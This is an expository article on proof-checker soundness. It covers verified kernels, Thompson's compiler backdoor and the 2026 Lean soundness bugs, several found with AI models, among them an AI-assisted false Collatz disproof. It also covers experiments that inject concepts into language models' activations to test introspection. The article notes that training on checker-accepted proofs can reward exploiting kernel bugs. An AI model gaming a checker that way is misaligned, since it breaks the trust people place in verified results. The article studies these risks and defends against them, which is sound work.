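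Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented in 2022, combines these results. It is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, and the main theorem is that every fact its machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. Candle uses the same logic as HOL4, so its soundness proof has to assume a sufficiently large universe of sets, much as Harrison's second theorem did. Milawa's proof needed no assumption beyond HOL because Milawa's logic is weaker than HOL.

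Benja Fallenstein and Kumar used the same kind of assumption to obtain a reflection principle. In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), they assume a large cardinal, a set so big that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. They use it to build a model of HOL inside HOL4 and then reason as follows:

1. If HOL proves P, then P is true in the model, because HOL's rules are sound.
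2. P has the same meaning in the model as it has outside it.
3. Therefore, if HOL proves P, then P.

Step 2 requires most of the work, since every type and constant in P must have a matching counterpart in the model. Their tool constructs a proof of this for each P. The argument as a whole uses the large cardinal, but the proofs in step 1 cannot, so it does not contradict Löb's theorem. An agent that reasons this way can approve a successor whose theory is weaker than its own. Fallenstein and Kumar also implemented a technique related to parametric polymorphism that lets a parent and its successor reason at the same level, but it requires assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

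### MetaRocq

In the proof assistants Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so the kernel is a type checker. A proof of "P implies Q", for example, is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.

MetaRocq is a project by Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues to verify a type checker for Rocq in Rocq. They proved that their checker accepts only correctly typed programs, and later that it accepts all of them. The proof assumes normalisation, the property that every correctly typed program finishes its computation. The checker relies on this property because it often has to run two expressions to tell whether they are equal.

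Rocq cannot prove normalisation, the property that every program finishes, for its own theory. A proof of a false statement would be a program, and if it finished, it would return a value of a type that has no values. Normalisation therefore implies consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory as strong as Rocq's cannot prove its own consistency.

Carneiro notes two further limits of MetaRocq in *Lean4Lean*. It assumes that the part of Rocq's kernel that decides which recursive programs are safe is correct, though that part has been a source of soundness bugs. It also lacks some of Rocq's features and cannot yet check the standard library. But the project has already found an error in a Rocq rule about removing unused variables.

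### Lean4Lean

Mario Carneiro took the opposite approach for Lean. He first wrote a checker that could handle everything Lean's users do, and then began to prove it correct. His checker, Lean4Lean, is written in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, while Lean's original kernel is written in C++. The version published in 2026 can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Checking Mathlib and the libraries it depends on takes 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the original kernel. On the three collections of proofs that Carneiro timed, Lean4Lean was 20% to 50% slower.

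Lean's theory does not have the normalisation property. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found a correctly typed proof whose computation never ends, and a version of it can also make Lean's equality test run forever. Carneiro therefore limited Lean4Lean to 1,000 nested calls to its main functions, which is enough for all of Mathlib. Beyond that limit, it stops with an error.

He has proved that the four main functions meet their specifications, so that if the checker reports that two expressions are equal, for instance, the rules of Lean's theory make them equal. Several parts of the proof are still missing:

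- It does not cover inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. The whole numbers are an example, since each is either 0 or the successor of another number. Lean4Lean checks such types in practice, but Carneiro has not yet formally defined what a declaration of one should add to the theory.
- It does not cover the function that adds new definitions and theorems. Carneiro considers this the most significant gap, because nobody can use a kernel without it.
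- It depends on some unproved properties of Lean's theory, such as the claim that any two types of the same expression are equal. Carneiro had published a proof of this in his master's thesis of 2019, but he later found an error in it. He still thinks the claim is true.

The work has already exposed a soundness bug in Lean. Lean stores a number with each expression so that it can quickly check whether the expression contains variables. The number has only a few bits, so it overflows when an expression has too many layers. When this happened, Lean printed an error message but continued with the value 0, which means "no variables". Carneiro showed that wrapping a variable in about 17 million layers of an operation that changes nothing would make Lean treat it as a constant. Lean would then count two different variables as equal, which would make it possible to prove a contradiction. He found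 the bug while investigating why he could not prove a lemma about the stored number.

Lean's developers changed the program so that it crashes instead of carrying on. But the definition inside Lean's logic still limits the size of the number, so the lemma remains false for enormous expressions that no run can now produce. Carneiro's proof assumes the lemma anyway. Lean could in principle derive anything from a false assumption, so readers have to check that the proof doesn't use the lemma's falsehood to reach its conclusion.

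Lean4Lean is only partly independent of the original kernel, because it follows the C++ code closely and uses the same data structure for expressions. A proof about Lean4Lean is therefore good evidence about the original, but the two are likely to share errors. Carneiro reports that most of the bugs and oddities he found were in both.

### The circularity argument and Metamath Zero

A checker may accept a proof of its own correctness because a bug lets it accept false statements. Before the overflow was fixed, for example, a user could have exploited it to make Lean accept a proof that its own kernel was sound. Carneiro discusses this circularity in his work on another system, Metamath Zero, which he presented in 2020.

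The risk is smaller when people write the proof in good faith. They usually work through the code piece by piece and get stuck where it is wrong, as Carneiro did. Their proof is very unlikely to contain 17 million layers of a useless operation in the right place by accident. Trying to verify a checker in its own logic is therefore a good way to find errors. But the finished proof is much weaker evidence for someone who knows only that the checker accepted it.

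Metamath Zero is Carneiro's attempt to build a checker that could serve as a foundation for others. It has a very simple logic and a compact format for proofs, so a small program can check them quickly. In 2020 it checked a large library of set theory in under 200 milliseconds.

He wants to prove that if the checker's machine code accepts a file, the theorems in the file follow from the axioms stated there. Like Milawa's fidelity claim, this does not imply that the axioms are consistent, so Gödel's theorem does not rule out a proof, and Peano arithmetic is strong enough for one. The 2020 paper presented the complete proof, down to the machine code, as a goal.

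Carneiro responds to the circularity by having other programs check the proof too. He wrote tools that translate Metamath Zero proofs into the formats of other proof assistants, including Lean. A false proof would then be accepted by all the checkers only if it could exploit a bug in every one of them. HOL4, HOL Light and related systems can also check each other's proofs, although Davis and Myreen wrote in 2015 that the method struggled with large ones. Translation doesn't help if the theorem itself is wrong, for example because it describes the processor incorrectly, so people still have to read the statement.

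In the table, the hardware belongs to every trusted base, as does the wording of the theorem.

| System | Theorem proved | Assumption needed | Trusted base left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milawa's own chain | Each new checker accepts only what level 1 can prove | Level 1's logic is sound | Kernel, Lisp runtime, operating system |
| Milawa on Jitawa | The machine code prints only true theorems or stops with an error | HOL is sound | HOL4 and its runtime, processor model, operating system |
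| HOL Light (Harrison) | HOL without infinity is consistent; full HOL is consistent | None beyond HOL for the first; a larger universe for the second | HOL Light's kernel, OCaml runtime, match between model and code |
| CakeML | The compiler's machine code behaves as its source requires | HOL is sound | HOL4 and its runtime, processor model, operating system |
| Candle | The machine code exports only facts valid in HOL | A large enough universe of sets | HOL4 and its runtime, processor model, operating system |
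| Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection principle | If HOL proves P, then P | A large cardinal | HOL4 and its runtime |
| MetaRocq | The checker accepts exactly the correctly typed programs of a large part of Rocq | Normalisation; a correct test for safe recursion | Rocq's kernel, the compiler that produces the running checker |
| Lean4Lean | The main functions follow Lean's rules, apart from inductive types and new definitions | Unproved properties of Lean's theory; one false lemma about stored numbers | Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime |
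| Metamath Zero (goal in 2020) | The machine code accepts only what follows from the stated axioms | Peano arithmetic is sound | Processor model, operating system, the checkers that accept the proof |

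## The record of errors in proof checkers and compilers

People who read a checker's source code, or prove theorems about it, still have to trust the compiler that turns the source into machine code. The proofs about Jitawa and CakeML avoid this by covering the machine code, but most checkers have no such proof. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler can carry a change that does not appear in its source code.

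### Thompson's compiler

Thompson described a C compiler with two hidden changes:

1. When it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, it adds an instruction to accept one extra password, which the attacker knows.
2. When it compiles its own source code, it adds both changes to the new compiler.

The second change works like a quine, because the compiler has to insert a piece of code that includes the inserting instructions.

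An attacker writes the changes into the compiler's source, compiles it once, and then restores the original source. The altered compiler turns the clean source into another altered compiler, and this continues as long as it detects its own source. Anyone who reads the source of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong, and recompiling both does not remove the changes. The worry partly predates Thompson's lecture, and *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) cites both the lecture and a 1974 security evaluation of the Multics operating system by Paul Karger and Roger Schell.

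### Checking a compiler with a second compiler

The best-known defence is diverse double-compiling, which Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out in detail. Let s be the source code of a compiler and A the machine code that someone suspects. An honest A reproduces itself exactly when it compiles s, but so does Thompson's compiler. The test therefore needs a second compiler T, from a different origin:

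1. Compile s with T, and call the result B.
2. Compile s with B, and call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

T and A translate programs differently, so the instructions in B will not match those in A. But if T translated s correctly, B behaves as s specifies, and C is exactly what a correct build of s produces when it compiles s. A and C are therefore identical unless A contains a hidden change, which C would lack.

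T can be slow, produce inefficient code and mistranslate other programs, as long as it translates s correctly. It could even contain a hidden change that doesn't affect how it compiles s. Compiling s must give the same output every time, so a compiler that writes the current date into its output would fail the comparison for a harmless reason. The person running the test also has to trust the computer and the program that compares the files.

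Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the very large and widely used C compiler GCC and a maliciously corrupted Lisp compiler from earlier work by Wolfgang Goerigk. When a compiler passes the test, its machine code corresponds to its source code, but the source code may still contain ordinary errors or an unnoticed back door.

### Soundness bugs

The errors found in Lean in 2026 were ordinary programming mistakes, not planted changes. The serious ones are soundness bugs. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a paper about a large collaborative project in Lean, defines these as kernel bugs that allow someone to prove a false statement, and says they are rare but do exist. People demonstrate such a bug by getting the kernel to accept a proof of False, which plays the same role in Lean as 0 = 1 does in arithmetic.

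Some theorems would still be true if Lean's theory were unsound but still consistent. Kang and Kim give the example of a proof that a program never misbehaves. If the program did misbehave, the theory could also prove that by calculation and would contradict itself. So the theorem is true as long as the theory is consistent. A kernel that accepts a proof of False gives no such guarantee.

In March 2026 a researcher used Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, to search for proofs of False. The search found seven in Rocq and some in independent checkers for Lean, but none in Lean's official kernel. That last result was weak evidence that the kernel was sound, because the kernel already contained a bug that became public in July. The bug affected every release of Lean 4 up to version 4.31.0, according to the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026).

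Patrick Hulin found the first of the July bugs with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug involves metaprograms, which run while Lean processes a file and can build definitions and proofs. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), a malicious metaprogram could make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from a stranger, which passes the finished proof to the kernel as a file of inert data.

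### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that a loop which halves even numbers and replaces an odd n with 3n + 1 reaches 1 from every starting number. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Lean's command for listing the axioms a theorem depends on showed none.

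Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported it. The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, whose definitions use the type inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), the kernel handled such types incompletely when they had "phantom" parameters, which their contents never use, and this bypassed the type checker. Comparator did not help this time, because the false proof still worked after export to a file.

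Nanoda did not have this bug but accepted the proof because of a different one, which Jeremy Chen had reported and Bailey's project had fixed about a week earlier. Kumar's proof passed only the older version. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained how the two bugs combined in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (August 2026). The official kernel did not check one part of the proof, so that part could contain anything, including an expression that the old nanoda would wrongly accept.

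Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the two bugs were found so close together, but he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become good enough to find bugs like these.

According to a comment by a co-author of *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a September 2026 post, Kumar used the false proof to promote his company, which relies on the verified checker Candle. The co-author added that everyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat.

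### The August and September fixes

The July reports led to a broader inspection of the kernel. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), published in August, list twelve changes to the kernel and related code. Five of them fix known soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of these bugs also affected people who used comparator without another checker.

In September, Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0 (2026) described three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

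- **Remembered comparisons.** The kernel often has to test whether two expressions are equal, and it stored the results. If it had found a equal to b and b equal to c, it treated a and c as equal without testing them. The direct test sometimes fails to recognise a true equality, so the answer for a and c could depend on earlier questions. A specially built input used this to create an inductive type whose rules contradicted each other.
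- **Propositions.** The kernel treats proofs differently from ordinary data, so it has to know which expressions are propositions. When it could not work this out for an expression, it answered "not a proposition" instead of rejecting the expression, and skipped a safeguard as a result.
- **Reference counts.** Lean's runtime counts how many places still use each object in memory, so that it can recycle the object when the count reaches zero. The counter has 32 bits. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make it overflow, and the runtime would then recycle memory that the kernel was still using.

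All three need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter when someone checks a stranger's proof but hardly at all when mathematicians check their own. The same release also requires a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean accept false results in rare cases.

| Bug | Location | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Nested types (July) | Kernel, inductive types | Lean4Lean had the same bug; an old version of nanoda accepted the proof because of another |
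| Remembered comparisons (September) | Kernel, equality test | Nanoda rejected both of the exploits that an OpenAI agent built |
| Propositions (September) | Kernel, type checking | Nanoda accepted the false proof; Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean does not have the bug |
| Reference counts (September) | Runtime | No effect on checkers that do not use Lean's runtime |

### Where the bugs were

The Collatz bug was in a part of the kernel that Carneiro's proof about Lean4Lean did not cover. Lean4Lean had the same bug because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code. The proposition bug was in ordinary type checking, which his proof does cover, and Lean4Lean seems not to have it. These two cases are weak evidence that proofs remove errors from the parts they cover.

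The bug in remembered comparisons arose because the kernel could give different answers about the same pair of expressions at different times, while the code for inductive types depended on consistent answers. The kernel's test was still sound, since any expressions it reported as "equal" were equal. Carneiro's theorem that Lean4Lean's answer of "equal" is always right would not by itself rule out such a bug, because it does not cover cases in which a checker fails to recognise an equality.

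No proof about a kernel's source code would have prevented the overflow in the reference counts. Lean4Lean is also a Lean program and runs on the same runtime. Gopinathan had already found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime in the spring, which he described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He found it by fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib, which means running it on huge numbers of random or damaged inputs. The theorem about zlib could be true and the program could still fail, because the theorem did not cover the runtime.

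Users can also enlarge the trusted base without changing the kernel. Lean's `native_decide` command settles a question by compiling and running a program. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that a proof using this command depends on the whole compiler, and that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of False. Before Lean 4.20.0, another command could report success for a theorem that had not gone through the kernel's normal check. In September the security company Trail of Bits displayed a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem with Lean's check marks beside it. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) attributes this to a bug in a function that splits strings, and states that the kernel was not at fault.

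### What agreement between checkers is worth

Suppose that a checker wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the false proofs it receives. If a second checker has the same failure rate and its errors are independent of the first one's, both will accept

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one false proof in a million. A third checker would make it one in a billion. These rates are invented, but the calculation shows why a second opinion is so attractive.

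The general formula is

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did).

The second factor equals 0.001 only if an invalid proof that the first checker accepts is no more likely than any other invalid proof to get past the second. For checkers that share code, the factor can be close to 1, as it was for Lean4Lean and the Collatz bug. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests checkers for Lean, sonanoda began as a copy of nanoda, while kiota was written from scratch. Counting checkers therefore overstates how many independent checks a user has. Even separately written checkers can fail on the same proof, as the official kernel and nanoda did with the September proposition bug.

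The Collatz proof violates the assumption in another way. Its two bugs were unrelated, so multiplying the checkers' error rates might have been roughly right for accidental errors. But an attacker chooses false proofs deliberately. If each checker has a bug and one proof can trigger both, the attacker can write that proof, and both checkers will accept it every time.

Security against an attacker depends on the chance that each checker has a bug the attacker can find and use. If this chance is 10% for each of two checkers, and the bugs occur independently and can be combined, the attacker has a 1% chance of being able to fool both. A third checker lowers this to 0.1%. More checkers still help, but far less than the first calculation suggested.

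The number of attempts matters too. Companies train language models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts. If a model submits ten million false proofs during training, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of passing, about ten will pass, and the training will reward whatever the model did to produce those ten.

A checker can also fail by comparing something with itself. When a proof file defines an inductive type, it includes the rules for computing with that type. The checker should derive these rules itself and compare them with the file's. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* is a false proof designed to catch checkers that instead compare the file's rules with themselves, a check that every file passes. The checker Nanoda accepted the false proof until its developers fixed the bug.

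### Many checkers or a single point of failure

When the Collatz bug came to light, de Moura wrote that "this is going to keep happening," because AI systems are very good at exploiting errors in kernels. But he argued in the postmortem that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. Users only have to keep both programs up to date. He also stressed that the bug was in the code, not in Lean's underlying theory. His team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

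In a June presentation, the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops Lean, argued that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither kernel would reveal alone. Nanoda's rejection of the two exploits in September is an example.

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, who have criticised formal verification since the 1970s, reject this view in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). Following Thompson, they argue that anyone who accepts a Lean proof also relies on the compiler that built the kernel and on the operating system beneath it. They also warn that mass-producing proofs creates a "Single Point of Collapse". If the kernel accepts a false theorem into a widely used library, every later proof that uses the library can inherit the error, and people will not read most machine-written proofs closely enough to notice.

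They are right about how far the damage could spread. But they blame nanoda's failure on blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, and in the Collatz case the two bugs were unrelated. The September proposition bug would have been a better example, since the same trick worked on both programs. It also counts against de Moura's argument, because an attacker does not always need two distinct bugs. A one-hour repair also does not help during the years before anyone reports the problem.

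Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the proof assistant Isabelle, asked a more practical question in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He noted that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. But systems such as HOL Light build inductive types outside the kernel from simpler principles, so a mistake in that code cannot produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles inductive types directly, and the Collatz bug was in that part of the kernel. Breitner has begun work on a tool, lean-inductive-models, that translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms. It caught both exploits of the remembered comparisons.

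The post about soundness bugs includes a $256 bet between Max, a formal-methods researcher, and Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms. Max bets that by September 2027 someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator but contains a flaw that experts need at least 48 hours to find. Thomas expects more soundness bugs, but he thinks such tricks are brittle and that people can expose them by examining a proof in several ways. For example, when someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Thomas is more worried about a small trick inside an enormous proof.

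Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day Lean's developers said that they had run it through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in it. No person can read the whole proof, so for now that confidence rests on the checkers and on people's reading of the theorem statement.

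Checking a published proof again later can still add evidence, provided someone has kept the file. The file is fixed, so an attacker can prepare it for the checkers that exist at publication but not for ones written or repaired afterwards. An updated nanoda, for example, no longer has the bug that let Kumar's file through. Wheeler's test benefits in the same way if the defender picks the second compiler after the attacker has finished.

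## Experiments that alter a model's internal state and ask what changed

People test a proof checker by giving it a proof they know is invalid. A language model's statements about itself are harder to test because nobody knows in advance which are true. Suppose a model says it hesitated between two answers. Its training text contains many descriptions of people hesitating, so it could say this whether or not anything in its activations resembled hesitation. Asking more questions wouldn't settle the matter, because the model could draw on the same text to answer them.

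Experimenters can check a model's report about its internal state if they create that state themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added chosen patterns to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and then asked the models whether they noticed anything.

### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria.

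- **Accuracy.** The description must be true. A model fails this criterion if it claims to know something that it doesn't know.
- **Grounding.** The description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer (the usual design for language models) is right, but it learned that sentence in training and did not examine its own design.
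- **Internality.** The influence must not pass through text that the model has already written. If a model keeps bringing up bread, it may read its own answer and conclude that something is pushing it towards bread. Any other reader could conclude the same.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model must register the state as a state of its own before putting it into words. Suppose someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", and then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and the next word comes out as "love". The sentence is true, but the model registered nothing about its state until the word appeared.

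Lindsey sought only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion, by asking the model a yes-or-no question. A tendency to say "love" does not by itself make the model answer "yes, I notice something unusual", so some further step must connect the two.

### How concept injection works

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of activations for every token. Concept injection changes these lists:

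1. Give the model the request "Tell me about bread" and record one layer's activations just before it answers.
2. Do the same for 100 other words, and subtract the average from the activations for bread. The difference is the concept vector for bread.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials. Then ask: "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"
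4. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, multiply the concept vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations of the same layer.

For example, if a layer had only two activations, they might be (3, 5) for bread and (2, 1) on average. The concept vector would be the difference, (1, 4), and at strength 2 the experimenter would add (2, 8) to the activations at each token.

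Lindsey tried injecting concepts at layers throughout each model, at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The model doesn't detect an injection that is too weak, and if the injection is too strong, the concept dominates the answer. With a strong "vegetables" vector, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent and reported an injected thought before naming the right concept. In one failed trial, the model denied noticing anything, used the word "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and then said it had detected amphitheaters. It could have found the word by reading its own answer.

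### What Claude detected

Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials with the injection at the best strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, no publicly released Claude model claimed to detect one. Claude Opus 4 performed about as well as Opus 4.1, and older models did worse. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best.

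When Lindsey replaced the concept vectors with random ones, the model needed a much stronger injection to notice anything, and even then noticed something in only 9 of 100 trials. When Lindsey left the explanation out of the prompt and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

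The success rate alone doesn't tell a user how far to trust a "yes". That also depends on how often the model says "yes" without an injection, and on how common injections are. Let h be the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of cases with an injection. Then

P(injection, given "yes") = hp / (hp + f(1 − p)).

The true value of f for Opus 4.1 may not be zero, because a model with a false-alarm rate of 3% would still produce no false alarms in 100 trials about 5% of the time. If h = 0.2, f = 0.03 and half of all cases involve an injection, as in the experiment, a "yes" is right with a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.015), or 87%. If only one case in a hundred involves an injection, the probability falls to 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.0297), or about 6%.

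Even in the experiment, a "no" from the model lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to about 45%, because the model misses most injections.

### Text, intentions and control

The injection might make the model misread its input, as if the word "bread" were in the text. To test this, Lindsey gave the models an ordinary sentence and injected an unrelated concept while they processed it. He then asked either for the word they thought about while reading it or for an exact copy of the sentence. Over 50 pairs of sentences and concepts, all the models did far better than chance at getting both answers right, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. But the Opus models did much worse without the instruction "Answer immediately". A model could also name the word without meeting the fourth criterion, if the injection just made it more likely to say that word.

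Another experiment used a feature called prefilling, which lets a user write the beginning of the model's answer. Lindsey prefilled a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called it an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 apologised less often and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen the word. Injecting the concept only after the word did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depends partly on its earlier activations, not only on what the conversation contains. This also means that someone who can alter those activations can make the model claim that it chose a word when it didn't.

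This effect was strongest just over halfway through the model, at an earlier layer than in the detection experiment, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

In a final experiment, Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. He then measured how closely their activations matched the vector for that concept. The match was closer when models were told to think about the concept, but it often stayed above the usual level even when they were told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about it had a similar effect. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require introspection.

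### A smaller open model and its prompt

Outside researchers cannot alter the activations of Claude models, so they have repeated the detection experiment on open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 2024 model with 32 billion weights. The researchers injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, and removed it before asking the question. The model keeps some results from earlier tokens in a cache, so it could detect the injection only through traces stored there. The researchers read the probability of "yes" directly from the model, so they did not have to collect thousands of answers.

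With a plain question, injection raised this probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the researchers added a document that explained how earlier internal states can influence later ones and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

The tests covered 24 combinations of questions and documents. The best combination reached 84% accuracy, where chance is 50%. It paired a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient with a document of meaningless filler text. Falsely telling the model that someone had retrained its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth, so the model apparently could not identify what had been done to it. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document about introspection instead lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. Detection rates therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, and a poor result with one prompt doesn't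 show that the model lacks the ability.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also converted each layer's activations into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The model carried information about the injection that usually didn't appear in its answer.

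### Detecting an anomaly but guessing its content

Lindsey's success rate combines noticing an injection with naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two separately, using 821 concepts and two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but its rate of correct naming never exceeded 13.9%.

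"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept was injected. If the models could partly detect the injected concept, their wrong guesses would often be close to it, such as "river" for "ocean".

Lederman and Mahowald also found ways to change naming more than detection. In the standard conversation, the model replies "Ok." to the explanation of the experiment. When they replaced this reply with the name of the concept, naming improved more than detection at every layer. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, naming became far less accurate. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that when a model does name the right concept, it does so because the injection makes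 it more likely to talk about that concept.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have some evidence for a richer ability. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a numbered list of nine concepts in random order and looked at which number it favoured. With the best prompt, it picked the correct number almost every time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". A tendency to say the word cannot explain a correct number. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that a trace of the concept may remain in the cache and match an item on the list without the model recognising it as injected.

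If Lederman and Mahowald are right, the model's "yes" is the only part of its answer that could come from introspection.

### Does the injection merely push the model towards "yes"?

The simplest explanation for a model saying "yes" when asked about injected thoughts is that the injection disturbs it and makes its usual answer, "no", less likely. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Victor Godet that supports this explanation. In Mistral-22B, injection made "yes" more likely by about the same amount for the question about injected thoughts as for questions such as whether the model believed that 1 + 1 = 3.

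Lindsey tested whether injection makes Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often in general by asking it 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But many of these questions were easy, and a slight bias toward "yes" is unlikely to change an answer the model is sure of. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injection hardly changed the probability of "yes" for clear factual questions, but raised it by up to 25.8 percentage points for questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

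Lederman and Mahowald used controls that resemble the original question more closely. For injections at many layers, Qwen3-235B answered "yes" as often when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about itself. They therefore focused on layers where this did not happen. Even at one of these, the model answered "yes" in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so a bias towards "yes" explains some of the apparent detections but not all of them.

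Macar and colleagues also tested the explanation that injection works by pushing activations in a "yes" direction, using Gemma 3 27B. If it does, pushing them the opposite way should make "yes" less likely. They took pairs of concepts, A and B, that the model detected well and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions, A − B and B − A. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model detected both injections, which a single "yes" direction cannot explain.

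Zou, Sun and colleagues (September 2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, removed "yes" as a possible answer. They showed the model ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or nowhere. The model had to answer with the label of that word or with "none". A general bias towards reporting something might stop the model from answering "none", but would not help it choose the right label. They scored only the first token of the answer, so they did not need a second model to grade it, and the model being tested could not infer anything from text it had already written in its answer.

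Three small models chose the right label far more often than the 10% expected from guessing, while random vectors of the same size gave results below chance. But Zou and colleagues had first selected the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the scores reflect performance under good conditions. Results also varied with the labels. When the digits were in random order, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" to only 13% of the prompts without an injection.

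Hahami and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025). According to Zou and colleagues' summary, the model's apparent success at yes-or-no detection came partly from a general shift towards answering "yes", but it still succeeded at harder tasks with ten sentences.

| Model and year of release | Study | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | Lindsey | About 20%, with the concept named | 0 of 100 |
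| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (2024) | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 0.3% with a plain question, 39.9% with the document | 0.2% and 0.8% |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | Lederman and Mahowald | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Lederman and Mahowald | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | Macar and colleagues | 10.8% at strength 2, about 39% at strength 4 | 0% |
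| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | Zou and colleagues | 66% located correctly | 12% |
| Qwen3 4B (2025) | Zou and colleagues | 54% located correctly | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Zou and colleagues | 44% located correctly | 37% |

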